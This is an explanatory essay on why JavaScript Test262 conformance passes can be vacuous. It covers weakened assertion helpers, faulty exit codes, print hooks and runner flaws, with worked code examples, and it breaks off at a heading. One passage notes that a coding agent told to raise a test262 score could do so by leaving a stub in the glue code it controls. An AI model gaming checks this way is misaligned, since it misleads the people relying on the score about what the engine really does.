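# Conformance tests that pass because the implementation supplies the checking functions

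## What a conformance suite needs from the implementation it tests

A conformance suite is a set of tests that checks an implementation against a specification. Programming languages, file formats and network protocols often have several independent implementations, and developers can use a shared suite to find where each one departs from the standard. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*, describes the aim as keeping different implementations compatible. The people who write a suite usually do not write the implementations, so they cannot know how each one will start, load a file or report an error. Every implementation therefore has to provide some of what the tests need to run.

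JavaScript's conformance suite is *Test262*, which held over 50,000 test files as of May 2025. TC39, the committee that writes the language standard ECMA-262, develops it in the open. The suite tests JavaScript engines, the programs that parse and execute JavaScript. These include V8 in Chrome and Node.js, SpiderMonkey in Firefox, JavaScriptCore in Safari, and small independent engines such as QuickJS. An engine normally runs inside a host, such as a browser or a command-line shell. The language standard defines no way to print a line or open a file, so the host gives scripts access to anything outside the engine.

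The test files are used with two more pieces of software, the harness and the runner. The harness is the shared code that tests call to make and report their checks. The runner feeds each test to the engine and records a pass or fail based on how the engine behaves. In test262, the harness itself depends on the engine being tested.

| Piece | Who writes it | What executes it |
|---|---|---|
| Test file | test262's contributors | the engine under test |
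| Assertion files, `assert.js` and `sta.js` | test262's contributors | the engine under test |
| `print` and the `$262` object | the engine's developers, or whoever adapts the engine to the suite | the engine and its host |
| Runner | the engine's developers, or volunteers | usually a separate program |

### The route of one test

INTERPRETING.md, the file in which Test262 tells the authors of runners how to treat a test, contains this short example:

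```js
var thisVal = null;
[null].forEach(function() {
  thisVal = this;
});
assert.sameValue(thisVal, undefined);
```

The test concerns `this`, a value that JavaScript passes with every ordinary function call. The array method `forEach` calls a given function once per element and by default passes `undefined` as `this`. In strict mode, an opt-in variant of the language with tighter rules, the function receives `undefined` unchanged; otherwise the engine substitutes the global object. The metadata above the code includes the flag `onlyStrict` because the expected answer is correct only in strict mode.

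The runner reads the metadata first. Because this file has a flag, the runner runs it once, with a `"use strict"` directive inserted at the very start of the text. Without a flag, it would have to run the file twice, once in each mode, which is why test262 scores count more cases than files. The runner also needs a new realm, a global environment with its own `Array`, `Object` and other built-ins, so that nothing an earlier test did to them carries over. With a command-line shell, a new process provides the realm, and eshost, a library that hides the differences between JavaScript hosts, starts one for each execution. Web Platform Tests, the browser vendors' shared test project, uses an iframe (a page embedded in another page), as its *Test262 Harness Integration* describes.

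Before the test begins, the host must add `print` and `$262` to the realm. The `print` function passes a string to the runner. The `$262` object has functions that create another realm, detach the memory from a buffer, request garbage collection or start a concurrent thread of execution, none of which an ordinary script can do.

The engine then evaluates `assert.js` and `sta.js`, which are plain JavaScript. `sta.js` (Ecma International, 2012) defines `Test262Error`, the suite's own error type, so that a test can tell a failed assertion from a `TypeError` or `RangeError` that it deliberately provokes. `assert.js` contains the assertion helpers. In the WebKit browser project's copy (Ecma International, 2017), `assert.sameValue` compares its first two arguments and returns if they match. Otherwise it composes a message and throws a `Test262Error`.

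The test itself then runs. If `forEach` and strict mode work, `thisVal` holds `undefined`, the helper returns, and the script ends. The helper increments no counter and prints nothing, so there is no record that it ran. If the engine had passed the global object instead, the helper would have thrown an error, and the script would have ended with an uncaught exception because the test contains no `catch`.

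The runner still has to learn how the script ended, and the way it finds out varies. *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026) scored JavaScript engines that AI models had written, and required them to exit with status 0 if the script finished without an uncaught exception. Any other status meant a parse error or an uncaught exception, with the error's name at the start of the error output. eshost returns an object with the printed text, the error output and an `error` field, which is null when the script threw nothing. In Web Platform Tests, a reporter script inside the iframe calls a function of the parent window with a status of 0, 1 or 2.

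INTERPRETING.md specifies how the runner must interpret a test's outcome. By default, a test passes if it completes without an uncaught exception, and any uncaught exception is a failure.

An ordinary positive test passes if it ends without an error, but two other kinds of test require the engine to produce a specific result. A negative test must end in an error of a stated type at a stated phase (parsing, module resolution or execution), and it fails if it ends cleanly. An asynchronous test, which finishes its work after the main script has ended, must call `print` with an agreed completion string, and the runner fails it if the string doesn't arrive in time.

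A runner cannot fix this just by requiring each test to execute at least one assertion, because some valid tests contain none. *Test262, Inside-out* (Pennisi, 2021) prints a test that assigns 12 to the global name `Object` and then restores the old value. It needs no assertion because it only checks that the assignment throws no error. INTERPRETING.md also has a flag, `non-deterministic`, for tests that can legitimately pass in more than one way, and warns that a pass on such a test does not guarantee that every assertion ran.

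### What makes a pass vacuous

A pass is evidence that an implementation has the behaviour a test is meant to check only if some implementation with that behaviour absent or wrong would fail the same test under the same harness. The harness here means everything that actually runs as part of it, including the host functions. If every implementation with the behaviour absent or wrong would also pass, the pass is vacuous.

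How much a pass adds to confidence in b depends on the ratio P(pass | b right) / P(pass | b wrong). When the harness cannot report failure, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and a pass does not change confidence. If a correct engine always passes and half of the plausible wrong ones do too, the ratio is 2, so a pass is weak evidence but not vacuous.

An engine can pass a test vacuously and still behave correctly. For example, an engine that handles strict mode correctly will pass the `forEach` test even if `assert.sameValue` does nothing. A passing verdict alone therefore cannot reveal the problem. Somebody has to change the implementation or the test so that the test should fail, and check whether it does.

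The definition holds H fixed while I varies, which takes some care with test262. Every engine can use the same source text for `assert.js`, but each engine executes that code itself, and each host supplies its own version of `$262`. Changing the engine therefore changes part of the harness. Strictly speaking, two engines with the same score on the same revision of the suite were tested with slightly different harnesses.

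*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term a little more narrowly, for a test case that passes although the feature under test never ran. In its benchmark, AI models write the software that connects a language model to its tools (also called a harness, but in a different sense from the one used here). In one scenario, a script directs that software to read a link pointing outside the permitted folder, and the test checks that the outside file's contents do not appear. Software that blocks the read passes, but so would software whose read tool does not work at all. The definition used here also covers a test that passes when the feature runs but gives a wrong answer, because nothing compares that answer with the right one.

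Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Pennisi, whose firm Bocoup maintained test262, ran tests in the wrong mode to see what would break. He found one test that kept its assertions inside a `catch` block, so an engine that wrongly permitted the assignment threw no error, skipped the block and passed. He also found negative tests with a second, accidental syntax error. JavaScriptCore had been passing one of these only because of that error, and it failed once the maintainers corrected the file. These are real vacuous passes, but the first type turned up in only one test, in a suite that he put at over 72,000 tests. They are also easier to fix, because the maintainers can correct a test once for everybody, while a fault on the engine's side of the harness can recur with every new engine, in code that the maintainers may never see.

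### Where a check can be lost

The assertion helper, the channel that reports the outcome, and the host function that sets up the condition under test can all fail on the engine's side. Any of these failures can produce the same result for the runner, a script that ended without reporting an error.

INTERPRETING.md allows anyone running the suite to override any function in the harness files. Someone who replaces `assert.sameValue` with an empty function gets a pass on the `forEach` test whatever `thisVal` holds. A fault in the engine can also stop a helper from working, even if nobody has changed the helper. Suppose an engine's `===` always returns true and its `!==` always returns false. WebKit's copy of `assert.sameValue` first evaluates `a === b` and then, to tell 0 from −0, evaluates `a !== 0 || 1 / a === 1 / b`. On this engine both expressions are true for any pair of values, so every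 call to `assert.sameValue` succeeds. The opposite helper, `assert.notSameValue`, would throw on every call, so a run of the whole suite would still expose this fault, but a subtler one could go unnoticed for longer.

Test262 also has tests for the helpers. One from the V8 project (2015) is the single line `assert.sameValue(NaN, NaN)`, which checks that the helper treats the "not a number" value as equal to itself. This test catches a helper that is too strict, but a helper that does nothing also passes it.

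Even a sound assertion is useless if its error never reaches the runner. If a shell displays an uncaught error and then exits with status 0, a runner that reads only the exit status counts the test as passed. Hosts also report errors differently. According to eshost's documentation, V8's shell reports errors on standard output, and all errors from Microsoft Edge arrive with the type `Error`, which is not enough for a negative test that requires a `SyntaxError`. In the extreme case, an empty program exits successfully without reading the test. Such a program passed roughly 79% of the cases in Seconds_0's contest before Seconds_0 added a safeguard.

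A problem before the first assertion runs can also keep a test from checking what it should. Some tests need a condition that ordinary test code can't reliably create, so the host has to create it. According to the description of one Test262 harness file, the host defines `$262.detachArrayBuffer`, which takes the memory away from a buffer so that a test can examine objects that still refer to it. If the function returns without detaching anything, the rest of the test runs normally and its assertions compare real values, but those values come from an ordinary buffer. The test then passes if an ordinary buffer gives the results expected of a detached one.

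INTERPRETING.md says that a host that cannot trigger garbage collection must throw an exception from `$262.gc`, so that the missing capability can show up as a failure. A `gc` function that returns without doing anything defeats this precaution. Faults of this type affect few tests, since only 1,305 of the 91,280 cases in Seconds_0's selection (about 1.4%) depended on `$262`, whereas a fault in the reporting channel can affect almost every positive test.

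### Why suites accept the dependence

Much of what test262 checks can be observed from outside the engine's process only through code that the engine runs. This includes whether two variables refer to the same object, whether a script can delete a property, and which `this` a function received. If the test printed its values and an outside runner compared the text, the engine would no longer do the comparison, but it would still execute the code that prints. Printing also loses distinctions. JavaScript converts −0 to the string "0", so `assert.js` needs a special case to show the minus sign in its error messages.

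Test262 defines a small interface and leaves each host to implement it, partly because hosts vary so much. Shells use different names even for the printing function, so an old command-line runner for the suite, described in Test262's *Console Runner*, took the name as an option, which a Node.js user would set to `console.log`. eshost's documentation covers fifteen hosts. Shells generally exit when a script has finished, while browsers stay open waiting for more code, so eshost appends a call that ends the session. TC39 lists six volunteer-maintained projects that can run the suite, on platforms from Node.js to .NET. A suite that prescribed one way to start a process, load files and return a result would exclude some of the engines it is meant to test. Leaving this work to each host seems a reasonable trade as long as the people who do it want to find their own bugs.

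Implementers of other languages noticed this weakness early. In 1998 contributors to the Scheme Requests for Implementation (SRFI), a process for proposing extensions to the programming language Scheme, discussed whether each proposal should include a test procedure that would return a true value if and only if the implementation conformed. A reply in the thread *Suggestion* objected that a true result means only that the implementation might conform, because it either passed every test or "bombed so badly as to return a bogus result". A false result means that it does not conform, and no result means that it crashed during a test. The reply proposed changing "if and only if" to "if". A conforming implementation would still have to return true, so a false result would still show that an implementation did not conform, but a true result would no longer be treated as proof that it did.

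The problem is rather acute in Scheme, where every value except false counts as true, so a garbage value counts as success. Test262 handles crashes better if its runner treats them as failures, as Seconds_0's did. But by default, a Test262 test passes if it finishes without reporting an error, which an engine can do by accident more easily than it can return the right answer.

The question has become more pressing because coding agents now build engines with a suite's pass rate as the stated goal, and often write the glue code too. The README of *jsse* (pmatos, 2026), a Rust engine with no human-written code, sets a goal of 100% on test262 and reports 99,020 passes in 99,020 runs. *writing a js engine using claude code* (2026) reports 97.4% on a chosen subset, and *we (web engine)*, a browser project meant to explore the limits of the AI model Claude, includes its own test262 runner. These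 scores don't imply that stubs produced them. But an agent that is told to raise the score and controls `print`, `$262` and the runner can do so by repairing the engine or by leaving a stub in the glue, and the score is the same either way. Agents also don't yet write checking code reliably. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of four coding agents wrote faithful validation harnesses for more than 63% of 291 tasks, although some of those failures came from checks that were stricter than the specification.

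## Assertion helpers that do nothing or check too little

A test262 test usually checks results by calling `assert`, `assert.sameValue`, `assert.throws` or a helper built on them. These are short JavaScript functions, so readers can work out from the code which faulty engines would still pass if a helper did less than it should.

### How the official helpers report a failure

The simplest helper in WebKit's copy of `assert.js`, from Ecma International, is `assert`. It takes a value and an optional message, and returns if the value is strictly equal to `true`. Otherwise it throws a `Test262Error`, even if the value counts as true in an `if` statement, as the number 1 does. The error has a default message if the test did not supply one.

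`assert.sameValue` compares two values by calling `assert._isSameValue`. If `a === b` is false, that function returns `a !== a && b !== b`, which is true only if both values are NaN, the one JavaScript value that does not equal itself. `assert.sameValue` makes this call inside a `try` block, so an error thrown during the comparison also results in a `Test262Error`.

`assert.throws` takes an error constructor and a function that should raise that kind of error. In condensed form, with shorter messages, the code is:

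```js
assert.throws = function (ErrorType, func) {
  if (typeof func !== "function")
    throw new Test262Error("no function to run");
  try {
    func();
  } catch (thrown) {
    if (typeof thrown !== "object" || thrown === null)
      throw new Test262Error("not an object");
    if (thrown.constructor !== ErrorType)
      throw new Test262Error("wrong constructor");
    return;
  }
  throw new Test262Error("nothing thrown");
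};
```

The helper rejects a call that gives it no function to run. Otherwise, it runs the function inside a `try` block. JavaScript code can throw any value, including a string or null, so the `catch` block checks that the thrown value is an object before reading its `constructor` property. That property must be the same constructor that the test named. The last line runs only if the function returned normally.

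Every failure path therefore ends in its own `throw` statement. In an older `assert.js` from Ecma International (2017), every failure path instead called `$ERROR`, a function that the accompanying `sta.js` from Ecma International (2012) defined to throw a `Test262Error`. An empty `$ERROR` would have silenced all the helpers at once. No function in the newer code can do that. An empty `Test262Error` constructor doesn't silence anything, because the `throw` statement still throws the object it creates. If the constructor is missing, the engine raises a `ReferenceError`, which also ends the test. Web Platform Tests would then report a harness error instead of a failure, but not a pass.

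Some helpers still depend on plain `assert`. For example, `verifyProperty` compares a property's value and its three attributes (whether scripts can write to it, whether loops list it, and whether scripts can delete or reconfigure it) with what the test expects, and collects the mismatches in one message. For a property with the value 1 where the test expected 2, a test by Waldron (2017) requires a `Test262Error` reading "obj['prop'] descriptor value should be 2; obj['prop'] value should be 2". Balter (2017) also requires the function to throw if the property does not exist. In the code that *Compatibility with Hardened JavaScript* (phoddie, 2024) proposed to change, `verifyProperty` passed its list of mismatches to `assert`, so an empty `assert` would have silenced those reports as well.

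`verifyProperty` tests how a property behaves as well as the attributes the engine records for it, because an engine can record that a property is read-only and still let a script overwrite it. The older property helpers tried the operation, and smikes, in *harness*, added a check of the recorded attribute before it, so an engine has to get both right. `verifyProperty` also tries to delete the property, which is then gone unless the caller asks for it to be restored, as another test by Balter (2017) confirms.

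### One check with five versions of the helper

The function `String.fromCodePoint` turns Unicode code points, the numbers that identify characters, into a string. The highest code point is 0x10FFFF, so the next number up must raise a `RangeError`. Test262's authoring guidelines use this rule in their model test. Reduced to its essentials, the check is:

```js
assert.throws(RangeError, function () {
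  String.fromCodePoint(0x110000);
});
```

Here are four weaker versions of `assert.throws` that somebody might write in place of the official one:

```js
// Empty
assert.throws = function () {};

// Ignores the result
assert.throws = function (ErrorType, func) {
  try { func(); } catch (e) {}
};

// Accepts any error
assert.throws = function (ErrorType, func) {
  try { func(); } catch (e) { return; }
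  throw new Test262Error("nothing thrown");
};

// Compares names only
assert.throws = function (ErrorType, func) {
  try { func(); } catch (e) {
    if (e.name === ErrorType.name) return;
    throw new Test262Error("wrong error");
  }
  throw new Test262Error("nothing thrown");
};
```

The table gives the verdict on five faulty engines, for a runner that counts crashes and timeouts as failures.

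| What the engine does with 0x110000 | Empty | Ignores the result | Accepts any error | Compares names only | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a string, with no error | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Raises a `TypeError` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Has no `fromCodePoint`, so the call raises a `TypeError` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Raises a `RangeError` from another realm | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
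| Crashes or never returns | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The empty helper and the one that ignores the result differ only in the last row. The helper that ignores the result still runs the callback, which shows that the engine can make the call without crashing. The empty helper never runs it, so a correct engine can fail if a later line of the test depends on something the callback should have changed.

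A helper that accepts any error can also hide failed assertions inside the callback. A failed assertion throws a `Test262Error`, which the helper accepts as the expected error. The official helper rejects it because its constructor doesn't match the expected one.

It is also easy to write a helper that seems to require an error but doesn't:

```js
try {
  func();
  throw new Test262Error("nothing thrown");
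} catch (e) {
  return;
}
```

The `catch` block catches the helper's own report, so this version is no better than ignoring the result. The official helper avoids this by throwing the report after the `try` statement ends.

Each realm has its own `RangeError` constructor, so an engine that keeps one set of error constructors for the whole process could raise an error with the right name from the wrong realm. A program that tests `e instanceof RangeError` would then get false. The official helper reports that the error has a different constructor with the same name. The older `assert.js` also rejected the error, but its message would have been the confusing "Expected a RangeError but got a RangeError".

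The ratio P(pass | b right) / P(pass | b wrong) roughly measures how much these differences matter. If a correct engine always passes and the five faults are equally common, the ratio is 1 for the empty helper, 5/4 for the one that ignores the result, 5/3 for the one that accepts any error, and 5 for the one that compares names. None of the five faulty engines passes with the official helper, so its ratio has no upper limit. Real faults are not equally common, and an unfinished engine probably lacks functions far more often than it mixes up realms. On such an engine, comparing names would be nearly as good as comparing constructors, and the ratio for accepting any error would be below 5/3.

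### When a missing function raises the right error

Calling a method that does not exist raises a `TypeError`. The `fromCodePoint` check expects a different error type, so the official helper catches the missing function. But a missing function can pass a test that expects a `TypeError`.

The guidelines give sample metadata for a test that `WeakSet.prototype.has` throws a `TypeError` if `this` is not an object. (A `WeakSet` is a collection that does not keep its members in memory.) The body of such a test could be:

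```js
assert.throws(TypeError, function () {
  WeakSet.prototype.has.call(1, {});
});
```

Suppose an engine implements `WeakSet` without its `has` method. `WeakSet.prototype.has` is then `undefined`, and reading `.call` from `undefined` raises a `TypeError`. `TypeError` is the constructor specified in the test, so the official helper returns and the test passes. An engine without `WeakSet` would fail, because reading an undeclared name raises a `ReferenceError`.

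The test still has some value, since it fails an engine whose `has` method returns false when it should throw. But a pass from an engine with no `has` method is vacuous in the narrower sense that Ge and colleagues use, because the feature under test never ran. If a developer then adds a `has` method that works for ordinary calls but does not check `this`, the engine starts failing this test, so its score can fall even though the engine has improved.

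Test authors can prevent this by first asserting that `typeof WeakSet.prototype.has` is `"function"`. Test262's helper for asynchronous code, `assert.throwsAsync`, offers some protection without that extra assertion. It requires the error to arrive through a rejected promise (an object that stands for a result still to come) and reports a failure if the function throws immediately. In the guidelines' example, `Array.fromAsync([], "not a function")` should produce a `TypeError`. If `Array.fromAsync` is missing, the call also produces a `TypeError`, but it throws immediately, so the helper reports a failure.

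### Equality checks that are too loose

`assert.sameValue` also has plausible weaker versions. JavaScript has a loose comparison, `==`, which converts between types, and a strict one, `===`, which does not. Neither does what test262 needs:

| Engine's answer | Correct answer | Empty helper | `==` | `===` | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"1"` | `1` | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
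| `0` | `-0` | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `NaN` | `NaN` | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |

A developer who writes a helper with `===` will probably discover the NaN problem quickly, because correct code fails. The zero problem is much easier to miss, because an engine that returns 0 for `Math.round(-0.4)` would pass even though the correct result is −0. The difference affects programs that divide by the result, since 1 divided by −0 is −Infinity.

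The official suite once had the same flaw. Its older `compareArray` helper, from Ecma International (2017), compared array elements with `!==`, so it accepted an array containing 0 where the test expected −0 and rejected a correct array if it contained NaN. A later version from Ecma International handles both values separately. Every engine that ran the older helper unmodified was checked with the same flawed comparison, so comparing scores between engines would not have revealed the problem.

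### What still works when a helper is empty

An engine with an empty `assert.throws` can still fail a test, because the stub removes only the checks that go through it. The engine still has to parse the file and run the rest of it, and the other helpers still work.

The full `fromCodePoint` test in the guidelines can still fail some engines even if both helpers are empty. Its first lines contain the string `'\u{10FFFF}'`, so an engine that cannot parse this form of escape rejects the whole file. The test then passes the result of `String.fromCodePoint(0x10FFFF)` to `assert.sameValue`. JavaScript evaluates a function's arguments before it calls the function, so an engine without `fromCodePoint` raises an uncaught `TypeError` whatever the helper does. The stubs help only an engine that has `fromCodePoint` but gets its results wrong.

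How a test refers to a feature can therefore decide whether an empty helper hides the feature's absence. A test by Balter (2019) makes this one check of `WeakRef`, a type of reference that doesn't keep an object in memory:

```js
verifyProperty(this, 'WeakRef', {
  enumerable: false,
  writable: true,
  configurable: true
});
```

The `WeakRef` test contains the name `WeakRef` only as a string. An engine without `WeakRef` therefore passes when `verifyProperty` is empty, unless the runner skips the test because its metadata lists `WeakRef` as a required feature. The corresponding test for `Promise`, by Shvayka (2019), includes the entry `value: Promise`. The engine has to look up `Promise` to build the argument, so if `Promise` is missing, the test ends in a `ReferenceError` whatever `verifyProperty` does.

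Attribute checks like these are common. phoddie found that over 1,500 tests failed when they checked the attributes of built-in properties that phoddie's project had deliberately made read-only. Some of those tests use older helpers or their own code instead of `verifyProperty`.

Negative tests don't depend on the assertion helpers, because the runner compares the error with the metadata. Tests with the `raw` flag don't use the harness. Asynchronous tests are more at risk of passing wrongly, because if `assert.sameValue` is empty, a wrong value causes no error and the test still prints its completion string.

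Test262 permits a no-op helper in one case. Tests for syntax errors call `$DONOTEVALUATE()` before the invalid code. The function throws a string, so an engine that starts to run the file instead of rejecting it fails with the wrong error. Some engines detect certain syntax errors only at run time. The guidelines let their developers replace `$DONOTEVALUATE` with an empty function for tests that they know will fail, so that they can still check the type of the error. This stub is much less harmful than an empty `assert.throws`, because the engine must still throw an error of the right type for the test to pass. A runner that also checks the phase in which the error occurs, as the rules require, will still fail the engine.

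Calling a missing helper raises an uncaught error, so the test fails. A check can disappear unnoticed only if a function with the right name exists and returns normally.

### Why so many tests share one helper

If each test checked for errors in its own code, a broken `assert.throws` would affect none of them. Test262 had tests like that, but some of their checks were worse than the helper's. One commit moved a group of these tests to `assert.throws`. In it, Pennisi explained that they did not assert the type of the error, or even that an error occurred, and so "cannot fail".

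The rewrite made more tests depend on one function, so more tests check nothing if that function is a stub. It still seems clearly worthwhile, because the old tests checked nothing on any engine and the new ones work unless the helper is disabled.

The choice is less one-sided for tests that used to rely on metadata, because `assert.throws` makes the check more precise but also more dependent on the engine under test. The change that first added `assert.throws` to the suite also converted a test about calling `Promise` on an existing promise. The test's metadata had specified a `TypeError` from anywhere in the file, so a `TypeError` from the line that created the promise would also have satisfied it. After the conversion, only an error from the call under test counts, but the engine now runs the comparison, which the runner used to do from outside.

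In another Test262 commit, Pennisi left a set of expected errors in the metadata because `assert.throws` could not express them. Syntax errors are the clearest example, since an engine that finds one in a file stops before it calls the helper.

### Engine bugs that disable a correct helper

Engine faults other than a `===` that always returns true can also stop the official helpers from reporting failures. The following cases are also hypothetical, but each follows from the code above.

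- **Errors that do not leave a function.** Many interpreters represent a thrown error as a special result, which each step of evaluation must pass on to the step that called it. Suppose that the code for ordinary function calls omits this. A failing `assert.sameValue` then ends early, and the test continues on the next line. `assert.throws` loses the callback's error, concludes that nothing was thrown, and throws a report that also disappears. Only an error raised at the top level of the test, outside any function, would reach the runner.
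- **A broken `throw` inside `catch`.** The official `assert.throws` reports a wrong error type from within its `catch` block. If the engine ignores a `throw` there, execution continues to the `return` statement. The helper still notices when no error occurs, but it now accepts any error.
- **One constructor for all errors.** A small engine might define `TypeError` and `RangeError` as two names for the same function. The comparison `thrown.constructor !== ErrorType` can then never tell them apart. An engine with this fault and no `fromCodePoint` would pass the `RangeError` check shown earlier.
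- **Strings that end too soon.** An engine written in C might compare strings only up to the first zero character. `assert.sameValue` would work for nearly all strings, but it would accept a wrong answer that differed only after such a character.

The string fault is the hardest of these to find, because the helper fails only on the values that the engine handles wrongly.

A feature can interfere with its own check, though in the documented example this made tests fail rather than pass. phoddie converted the test for `Array.prototype.join` to use `verifyProperty`. That helper deleted `join` to check whether it was configurable, then called `join` to build its error message. JavaScript evaluates the message even when there is no error to report, so the harness broke. A reviewer pointed out that `Function.prototype.call` would cause the same problem. The harness now saves references to such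 functions when it loads, which protects the helpers from changes a test makes but not from an engine whose `join` was wrong from the start.

### Replacing a helper on purpose

Developers can also have good reasons to replace a helper. Test262 allows them to override harness functions and does not require the replacements to be equally strict.

phoddie's project is a case where this permission is useful. Hardened JavaScript is a variant of the language in which a program can freeze all the built-in objects, a step called lockdown, so that no later code can tamper with them. This is why those 1,500 or so tests failed: they expect scripts to be able to change built-in properties. phoddie proposed a new helper that would expect frozen properties after lockdown. A reviewer, ptomato, did not want special code in the shared harness for behaviour that departs from the standard. He suggested that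 test262 make the new helper do the same as `verifyProperty`, and that Hardened JavaScript override it in its own copy. phoddie agreed.

The override keeps the check but changes the expected answer, so an engine that still lets a script overwrite a built-in property after lockdown would fail. But the resulting score no longer measures conformance to the published standard, and another reviewer pointed out that a fully locked-down environment does not comply with that standard.

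Firefox's encoding tests use a replacement that really is weaker. It is a shim, a thin layer that translates calls written for the Web Platform Tests harness into calls to Firefox's own test shell. The shim compares values with `==`, accepts any value that counts as true, and compares errors by name only. According to a comment in the code, the equality comparisons are "less precise" than the original's, but this does not currently affect any results. That is plausible for tests that mostly compare text, because `==` and `===` give the same answer for two strings. It would no longer be true if someone added a test that depended on the difference between `"1"` and `1`.

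A hand-written stand-in can also do real checking. The rose-ash project, which runs JavaScript by translating it into another language, SX, replaces test262's harness files with a 3.6 KB text named `HARNESS_STUB`. Processing this text took about 15 seconds in every worker session until giles (2026), in *test262 scoreboard*, cached the translation. With an engine this slow, developers have a practical reason to keep the harness short.

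The stand-in can report failure. In a run of 300 tests of `Math`, `Number` and `String`, 115 passed, 174 failed and 11 timed out. Of the failures, 128 were `Test262Error`, which an empty set of helpers would never have produced. The scoreboard doesn't break the failures down by helper, so the file could still contain a weak `assert.throws` alongside a strict `assert.sameValue`. Another 37 failures were "TypeError: not a function", which an engine reports when a test calls a function the engine lacks. If those calls had been inside checks that expected a `TypeError`, they could have counted as passes.

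A second scoreboard, rose-ash's *test262 scoreboard*, uses the same revision of test262 and records 162 passes and only 83 assertion failures. Most of the difference is in the `Number` tests, where one run has 44 passes and the other 77. Either engine repairs or a more lenient `HARNESS_STUB` could have increased the passes and reduced the assertion failures. Repairs are the natural explanation for a project under active development, but the two scoreboards alone are not enough to rule out a more lenient stub.

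## Exit codes, print hooks and the score of an empty program

When an assertion helper throws, the error exists only inside the engine. The runner is usually a separate program, so it needs an external signal, such as an exit status or a line of text. Different kinds of test use different signals, so a single fault in the engine's reporting code can raise the score on one kind and lower it on another.

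### Exit status in positive tests

In the contest that Seconds_0 ran, each engine was a command-line program that received a list of files. It evaluated them in order in one realm, with the harness files first and the test last. If a failed assertion or anything else left an error uncaught, the engine's `main` function had to turn it into a nonzero exit status. Here is a `main` function that fails to do so:

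```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
  for (int i = 1; i < argc; i++)
    run_file(argv[i]);  /* false after an uncaught error */
  return 0;
}
```

`run_file` returns false after an uncaught error, but `main` ignores the result, so the engine still exits with a success status. The rest of the engine may work correctly and even print its error messages. But if the runner checks only the exit status, every ordinary positive test passes unless the engine crashes or hangs, and every negative test fails. Positive tests far outnumber negative ones, so an unfinished engine's total score jumps. Scoring the two groups separately makes the fault easy to spot, because the score on negative tests drops to zero.

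If the exit status is always nonzero, every positive test fails and only negative tests can pass. Developers will probably notice this fault sooner, because it makes their engine look worse than it is.

A crash also produces an abnormal exit, so a runner that accepted any abnormal exit as an error would pass an engine that crashed on invalid code. Seconds_0's runner counted a crash as a failure even in tests where the correct result is an error.

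### Error type and phase in negative tests

An engine passes a negative test by rejecting the code, so a program that rejects all code can pass too. Checking the error's type helps little, because nearly all negative tests expect the same type. Seconds_0 counted 4,647 negative tests in the contest's selection, and 4,581 of them require a `SyntaxError` during parsing. A program that printed `SyntaxError: no` and exited with status 1, without opening a file, would pass all 4,581.

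An unfinished engine can behave like this by accident. If it can't yet parse some of the syntax in `assert.js`, it stops at that first harness file with a `SyntaxError`, before it reaches the test. Seconds_0's runner looked at the exit status and the first line of the error output, and neither identifies the file that caused the error. So the engine would pass the syntax-error tests without reading them. Checking the phase wouldn't help, because the error occurs during parsing, but in the wrong file.

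Test262's rules require a runner to enforce the phase, but Seconds_0's runner only recorded it. This probably makes little difference to the syntax-error tests, because their call to `$DONOTEVALUATE()` already catches most engines that start to run the file.

The runner in *we (web engine)* is much less strict. It reads the expected error type from the metadata but never uses it, and any error counts as a pass on a test that should fail during parsing. For example, an engine that does not support private class fields rejects both valid and invalid uses of them, and the runner counts each rejection of an invalid use as a pass. The runner also treats tests that should fail at run time as positive tests, so an engine fails them if it correctly raises the error and passes if it doesn't.

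That runner also gives the test file to the engine without adding `assert.js` or `sta.js`. Unless the engine's `evaluate` function adds them, a call to `assert.sameValue` throws a `ReferenceError`, so a correct engine fails the test, while a program that only parsed the file would pass. Such a program would fail some of the tests for strict-mode syntax errors, because the runner does not insert `"use strict"` either, but it could still score higher than a complete engine.

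All of this happens inside a Rust test function that prints the totals but never checks them. If the folder of test files is missing, the function prints a message and returns. Rust's `cargo test` command would therefore report success for that function whatever the score, even if it ran no tests.

A small project's runner can avoid these faults. According to the documentation of *kataan 0.0.4*, a Rust package that includes a JavaScript engine, its runner loads the harness files and checks that a negative test fails at the declared phase with the declared error type.

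### The completion string in asynchronous tests

An engine that never runs a test's callbacks can still finish the main script without an error, so a successful exit status doesn't show that an asynchronous test passed. Test262 therefore has these tests print a completion string.

Many of these tests use `asyncTest`, a helper by Igalia (2022), a software consultancy that works on browser engines. It calls the test function, which returns a promise. If the promise succeeds, the helper calls `$DONE()`, and if the promise fails, it calls `$DONE(error)`. The `$DONE` function comes from the harness file `doneprintHandle.js`. In condensed form, the version from Ecma International is:

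```js
function $DONE(error) {
  if (error) {
    print('Test262:AsyncTestFailure:' + error);
  } else {
    print('Test262:AsyncTestComplete');
  }
}
```

If the host's `print` does nothing, the string never reaches the runner and the test times out, which lowers the score. An engine that never runs its promise callbacks also scores lower. Some runners report the omission explicitly. *test262 errors*, a list of failures from the runner for the QuickJS engine, has the entry "$DONE() not called" for a test of modules that wait for one another.

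A test that never reports a result raises the score only if the runner counts the missing report as a pass. An older patch from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, shows how that could happen. It defined a `$DONE` function for V8's test shell that called `quit(1)` after an error and `quit(0)` otherwise, so the shell's exit status reported the result. If the callbacks never ran, `$DONE` was never called, and a shell that then ended normally would also exit with status 0. A runner that read only the exit status could not have distinguished this from a test that completed without error.

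The official `$DONE` has a smaller weakness in its first line, which makes it report a failure only if its argument is truthy. If an engine correctly rejects a promise but loses the reason, the callback receives `undefined`. `asyncTest` then calls `$DONE(undefined)`, which prints the completion string, so a failed assertion inside an asynchronous test becomes a pass. The synchronous tests would not reveal the fault, because their errors do not go through promises. An asynchronous test that checked the reason for a failure would find it missing, but if the test reported this by rejecting another promise, the engine would lose that reason too.

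A replacement `$DONE` that ignores its argument has the same effect on every engine. If `$DONE` is missing, `asyncTest` throws a `Test262Error`, which exposes an incomplete set of harness files.

The runner also needs a rule for when to stop reading output, because a test might print the completion string and then a failure message if an error occurs later or something calls `$DONE` twice. Seconds_0's runner waited for the engine to exit and passed the test only if no failure message had appeared. An engine that printed the completion string but never exited failed the test. This is stricter than test262 requires, but it means the runner can't miss a late failure.

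### What the empty program scored

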